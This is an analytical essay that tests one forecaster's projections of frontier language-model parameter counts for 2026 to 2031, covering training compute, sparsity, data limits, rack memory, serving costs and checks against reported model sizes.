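1. **Training compute.** Nesov assumes that a leading AI company will have 10 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity by the end of 2027 and will use 3 GW of it to pretrain its largest model. That is about 2.4 million Nvidia Blackwell processors (two to a chip), each capable of $2.5\times10^{15}$ FLOP a second at 8 bits. Running for three months at 40% of that speed, they would do about $2\times10^{28}$ FLOP.
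2. **Active parameters.** He assumes 240 training tokens per active parameter. With $C = 6ND$, this gives $N = \sqrt{C/1440}$, or 3.7 trillion active parameters trained on 900 trillion tokens.
3. **Data.** He assumes that only 200 trillion different tokens are available, which is 4.5 times too few. He splits the shortfall equally between a larger model and repeated data. Both go up by a factor of $\sqrt{4.5}$, or 2.1, so the model has 7.9 trillion active parameters and trains on all the data about twice.
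4. **Total parameters.** If the model uses one parameter in 30 for each token, it has about 240 trillion in total.
5. **Memory.** At 4 bits per parameter, with half the memory left for key-value caches, each terabyte of memory holds a trillion parameters. Nesov expects Nvidia's planned Kyber rack to have about 110 TB, so four racks could hold 442 trillion.

The limit of four racks comes from speed, because every pass has to go through the racks one after another. If a rack needs $t$ milliseconds to read its whole memory, a pass through $n$ racks takes about

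$$\frac{(n+1)\,t}{2}$$

because each rack reads its half of the parameters but only a fraction of the caches. Nesov wants 80 tokens a second and assumes that speculative decoding yields three tokens per pass, so a pass can take at most 37.5 milliseconds. With $t$ at about 13, that allows four racks.

The same steps give the rest of the forecast:

| Year | Training compute | Active parameters | Total parameters | Passes over the data | Memory limit on total parameters |
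|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.3\times10^{27}$ FLOP | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | under 1 | 20 to 27 trillion |
| 2027 | $6\times10^{27}$ | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.3 | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | $2\times10^{28}$ | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 2.1 | 442 trillion |
| 2029 | $8\times10^{28}$ | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 2.9 | 1,700 trillion |
| 2030 | $1\times10^{29}$ | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 3.1 | 2,900 trillion |
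| 2031 | $2.2\times10^{29}$ | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 3.9 | at least 1,700 trillion |

For 2026 and 2027, Nesov assumes that one parameter in eight is active, with 120 tokens per active parameter. He switches to one in 30 only in 2028, when he expects racks with enough memory for it.

Most of the growth in total model size between 2026 and 2028 therefore comes from the switch to a sparser design and the shortage of data, rather than from extra compute. Before rounding, the total grows 22-fold, the product of 3.75 from the sparser design, 2.1 from the data shortage and 2.8 from extra compute. Nesov makes a similar point. He estimates that the 2028 model has perhaps 20 times the effective training compute of the 2026 model, whereas a model 24 times larger would need about 580 times the compute if nothing else changed.

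He also describes his figures as a rough minimum for the biggest models ("at least about this big"), because inactive parameters cost little to run.

### How far the 2028 figure moves

When data is short, the first four steps combine into one formula:

$$N_{total} = s\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{3/4} r^{-1/4}\,U^{-1/2}$$

Here $s$ is the ratio of total to active parameters, $r$ is the ideal number of tokens per active parameter, and $U$ is the number of different tokens available. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

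| Assumption changed | Total parameters in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 240 trillion |
| One parameter in 27 active, as in Kimi K3 | 210 trillion |
| One parameter in 8 active | 63 trillion |
| 20 tokens per active parameter | 440 trillion |
| 1,000 tokens per active parameter | 165 trillion |
| 400 trillion different tokens | 170 trillion |
| As much fresh data as the model can use | 110 trillion |
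| Training for nine months instead of three | 540 trillion, more than the racks can hold |
| Half the memory in each Kyber rack | 220 trillion |
| Four of Nvidia's current Vera Rubin racks | 83 trillion |

Sparsity matters most, because the total parameter count is proportional to $s$. Nesov's ratio of 30 is close to that of recent Chinese models, but he thinks their developers chose it because they lacked the compute to train and run more active parameters. A company with plenty of compute might choose a lower ratio. He also says that high sparsity helps less when data is scarce, yet he forecasts a move to sparser designs as data runs short. Jha's team found that the harm from repeated data rises with the total parameter count, which is another reason to doubt that move.

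The number of tokens per parameter has little effect on the forecast model size. A 50-fold change, from 20 to 1,000, changes the size by a factor of 2.7. The ideal number of tokens is not available in any case, so changing the ratio mostly changes how often the data is repeated. Nesov's figure of 240 is uncertain, but an error in it would have a limited effect on the forecast. He starts from 40 tokens per parameter for dense models, based on Meta's report on Llama 3, and multiplies it by six because a 2025 study found that very sparse models need six times as many. One commenter objected that the best ratio rises with compute. Nesov expects it to stay fairly stable, but none of the experiments came close to $10^{28}$ FLOP.

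In this method, having less data makes the model larger. This follows from Nesov's rule for splitting the shortfall, which he bases on a loose reading of one paper. A developer who repeated the data 4.5 times instead would need only 110 trillion parameters.

Memory would have to fall by almost half to have any effect, but it could fall by more than that. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026), the analyst firm SemiAnalysis expects problems with circuit boards to delay Kyber until 2028. Nvidia replied, "Our roadmap is intact." The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* adds that Nvidia has scrapped a stopgap two-rack design and a more powerful version of the Rubin Ultra chip. Nesov allows a year after release for companies to install enough racks, so a delay to 2028 would push his 2028 memory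 limit back to 2029.

Memory chips are also scarce. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Levi Li, 2026) reported in August that Nvidia was testing versions of its next chip with much less memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* puts the smallest at 192 GB, a third less than a current Rubin chip. Four racks of 72 such chips would hold about 55 trillion parameters.

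Nesov's speed calculation is optimistic too, since it assumes that chips read memory at their full rated speed. Epoch AI found that current racks reach about 30% of that speed. At that efficiency, and at Epoch AI's minimum of 35 tokens a second, a model could span only two or three Kyber racks. These would hold 220 to 330 trillion parameters, just about enough for the model size forecast for 2028.

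Nvidia isn't the only supplier, however. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, an earlier forum comment, singled out Google's Ironwood chips as able to efficiently serve models with tens of trillions of parameters. Google was building them in 2026 for itself and Anthropic. A delay to Kyber might therefore affect some companies much more than others.

From 2029 onwards, the forecast depends on systems that join eight Kyber racks into one. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, list a multi-rack system called Feynman NVL1152 among the company's announced plans, and 1,152 is eight times the 144 chips in a Kyber rack.

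### Will there be enough compute?

Nesov's compute figures look reasonable up to 2028. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Nesov's figures grow about fourfold a year from 2026 to 2028 and then 2.2-fold a year until 2031. His starting figure of $1.3\times10^{27}$ FLOP is plausible as well. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, and a year of fivefold growth would take that past his figure.

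The 2028 run would need computing power equal to about 3 million Nvidia H100 chips. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028. Hyperion would be enough if Meta used most of it for a single model. The assumption of 10 GW for one company also has some support. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 GW and internally expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027.

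Longer training runs could raise the compute further. Epoch AI found that runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and would reach about nine months by 2027, after which extending them further stops being worthwhile. Nesov assumes three-month runs throughout.

After 2028, growth is much less certain. OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the industry as a whole, partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies used 15% to 20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. From then on, they could grow only as fast as chip production. Keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling the industry's capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

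Recent figures are mixed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Funding is also getting tighter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* noted in June 2026 that capital spending at five large cloud companies was on course to exceed their cash from operations by the third quarter.

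*Slowdown After 2028*, another forum post, estimates how fast training compute will grow when budgets stop rising. Growth falls from about 3.55-fold a year to about 1.4-fold, the rate at which chips get cheaper. Epoch AI now puts that rate at 1.49-fold a year. If growth dropped to 1.4-fold after 2028, Nesov's method would give about 500 trillion parameters in 2031 instead of 1.4 quadrillion.

### Four reasons to expect smaller models

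**Serving costs.** Heavy use favours smaller models trained for longer, and Erdil gave this as the reason models shrank in 2023 and 2024. This pressure towards smaller models could return. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold. It expected everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper models if a shortage came. Supply has since looked a little better. In November, Epoch AI reported that capacity for agents' work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

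Nesov replies that the price would be bearable. He guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5, which costs $10 per million input tokens, is the 10-trillion-parameter model of 2026. The 2028 model would have six times as many active parameters, but arithmetic on the newer chips would be 1.8 times cheaper, so the same profit margin would give a price of about $33 per million input tokens. That is expensive but not absurd for a company's best model, and in a shortage the model would go to the customers willing to pay the most.

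Scarce data also limits how far a developer can shrink the model. Suppose a company used $2\times10^{28}$ FLOP to train a model with only 1.3 trillion active parameters, the size Nesov expects for 2026. It would have to train on about 2,600 trillion tokens, or 13 passes over 200 trillion. In experiments by Jha's team, mixtures of experts got noticeably worse after about four passes. The company would probably build a larger model or use less compute for pretraining.

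There may be more training data than Nesov assumes. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that developers will have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, including images, audio, video and repeated passes. That would support training runs of $6\times10^{28}$ to $2\times10^{32}$ FLOP, and even the low end is enough for the 2028 model.

A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* thought such counts overstate how much there is to learn. For teaching a model to analyse a building's purpose, the commenter argued, descriptions of 10,000 churches are close to 10,000 repetitions of one example. The reply was that ordinary scaling laws already reflect this, since they come from models trained on real, repetitive text. That seems right for fresh data, but it applies less to a second or third pass over the same churches, which the forecast requires from 2028.

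**Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.** Developers can spend compute on practice after pretraining instead of on a larger pretrained model. Chajdas, commenting in a forum discussion, thought future models might get 99% of their training from reinforcement learning and be much smaller than the Chinchilla rule suggests. If that compute came out of Nesov's $2\times10^{28}$ FLOP, the effect would be large:

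| Share of the compute spent on reinforcement learning | Total parameters in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 240 trillion |
| Half | 140 trillion |
| 90% | 42 trillion |
| 99% | 11 trillion |

The last row would mean almost no growth from 2026. But Nesov sets aside only 3 of a company's 10 GW for pretraining, so the company could do a lot of reinforcement learning with the rest. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always favour small models. Hilton's team found that larger models make better use of an environment that takes a lot of compute to run, as software tests can.

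Longer reasoning adds to serving costs, but a developer can respond with fewer active parameters and smaller caches and still keep the total high.

**Better small models.** Chajdas pointed to Chinese developers whose newer models were smaller than their older ones. MiniMax's M2 was much smaller than its M1, and a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters nearly matched one with 235 billion. He wouldn't have been surprised if DeepSeek's V4 had been smaller too. But V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 2.4 times as many as DeepSeek-V3, though DeepSeek later sent its users to the smaller V4.1-Flash.

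Both trends can continue at once, because methods that improve small models usually improve large ones too. Models also still seem to need parameters to store rare facts. This objection therefore applies more to the size of typical models than to that of the largest.

I find the data and reinforcement-learning arguments the strongest of the four because they are about the largest model a company would choose to train, while the other two are mostly about which model people use every day.

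### Checking forecasts against real models

Nobody has confirmed a finished model with 10 trillion parameters, but several companies have apparently tried to build one. Free Press Journal's *ByteDance Is Reportedly Training A 10 Trillion-Parameter AI Model* describes an effort by ByteDance, reported in August 2026. Elon Musk said in April that xAI was training models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026).

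Musk's own forecast was far off on timing. In November 2025, he said that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4, and xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. In November 2026, Musk thought it might need another two or three months, and it was still unreleased in early December. In the meantime, his engineers spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training and running models. Forecasts based only on chips and power don't account for delays like this.

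For 2023, Nesov's method suggests a size of 1.3 trillion parameters, reasonably close to the unconfirmed figure of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. For 2024, it gives 4.2 trillion based on the available compute, but the servers of the time could hold only 1.1 to 1.3 trillion, which is consistent with models shrinking that year. He knew about both developments when he wrote, so neither is a real test of the method.

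Two models with roughly known size and compute allow a better check:

| Model | Training compute | Total parameters by Nesov's method | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP | 6.7 trillion (one in 8 active) | 3 trillion |
| MAI-Base-2 | about $2.4\times10^{25}$ FLOP | 3.9 trillion (one in 30 active) | 2.8 trillion |

The method overestimates the size of both models, by factors of 2.2 and 1.4. Part of the error for Grok 4 probably arises because its compute includes reinforcement learning. Two models are too few to establish a bias, but they don't support treating the forecast as a minimum. If the 2028 forecast were too high by the same factors, the largest model that year would have 110 to 170 trillion parameters.

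### Do the forecasts cover agents that act in real time?

These forecasts cover an agent only if it can send its observations to a data centre and wait for the answer. Nesov's target of 80 tokens a second suits a chatbot or a software agent. A robot could use a model of this size if the model, like ScaleVLA, processed its input in one pass and generated no text. A pass through four Kyber racks would take about 33 milliseconds at full memory speed, or 110 milliseconds at the efficiency Epoch AI measured. Even with time added for the camera, the network connection and the action network, the total could fit within a 400-millisecond chunk of commands.

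A robot that has to react within 50 milliseconds or keep working without a connection would need a model that runs on board. Jetson Thor, the robot chip with 128 GB of memory, could store at most 256 billion parameters at 4 bits each, about a thousandth of the 2028 forecast, and could run far fewer at a useful speed.

None of the forecasts covers the size of onboard models. As a rough guide, if robot chips improve by 49% a year, the rate at which performance per dollar has been rising for AI chips in general, they will improve by a factor of 7.3 over five years. The largest dense model that Jetson Thor's successor could run would then have about 15 billion parameters if it produced one command per run, or 80 billion if it produced commands in chunks of eight. Robot chips may improve more slowly, because memory bandwidth usually limits them and high-bandwidth memory is expensive and scarce.
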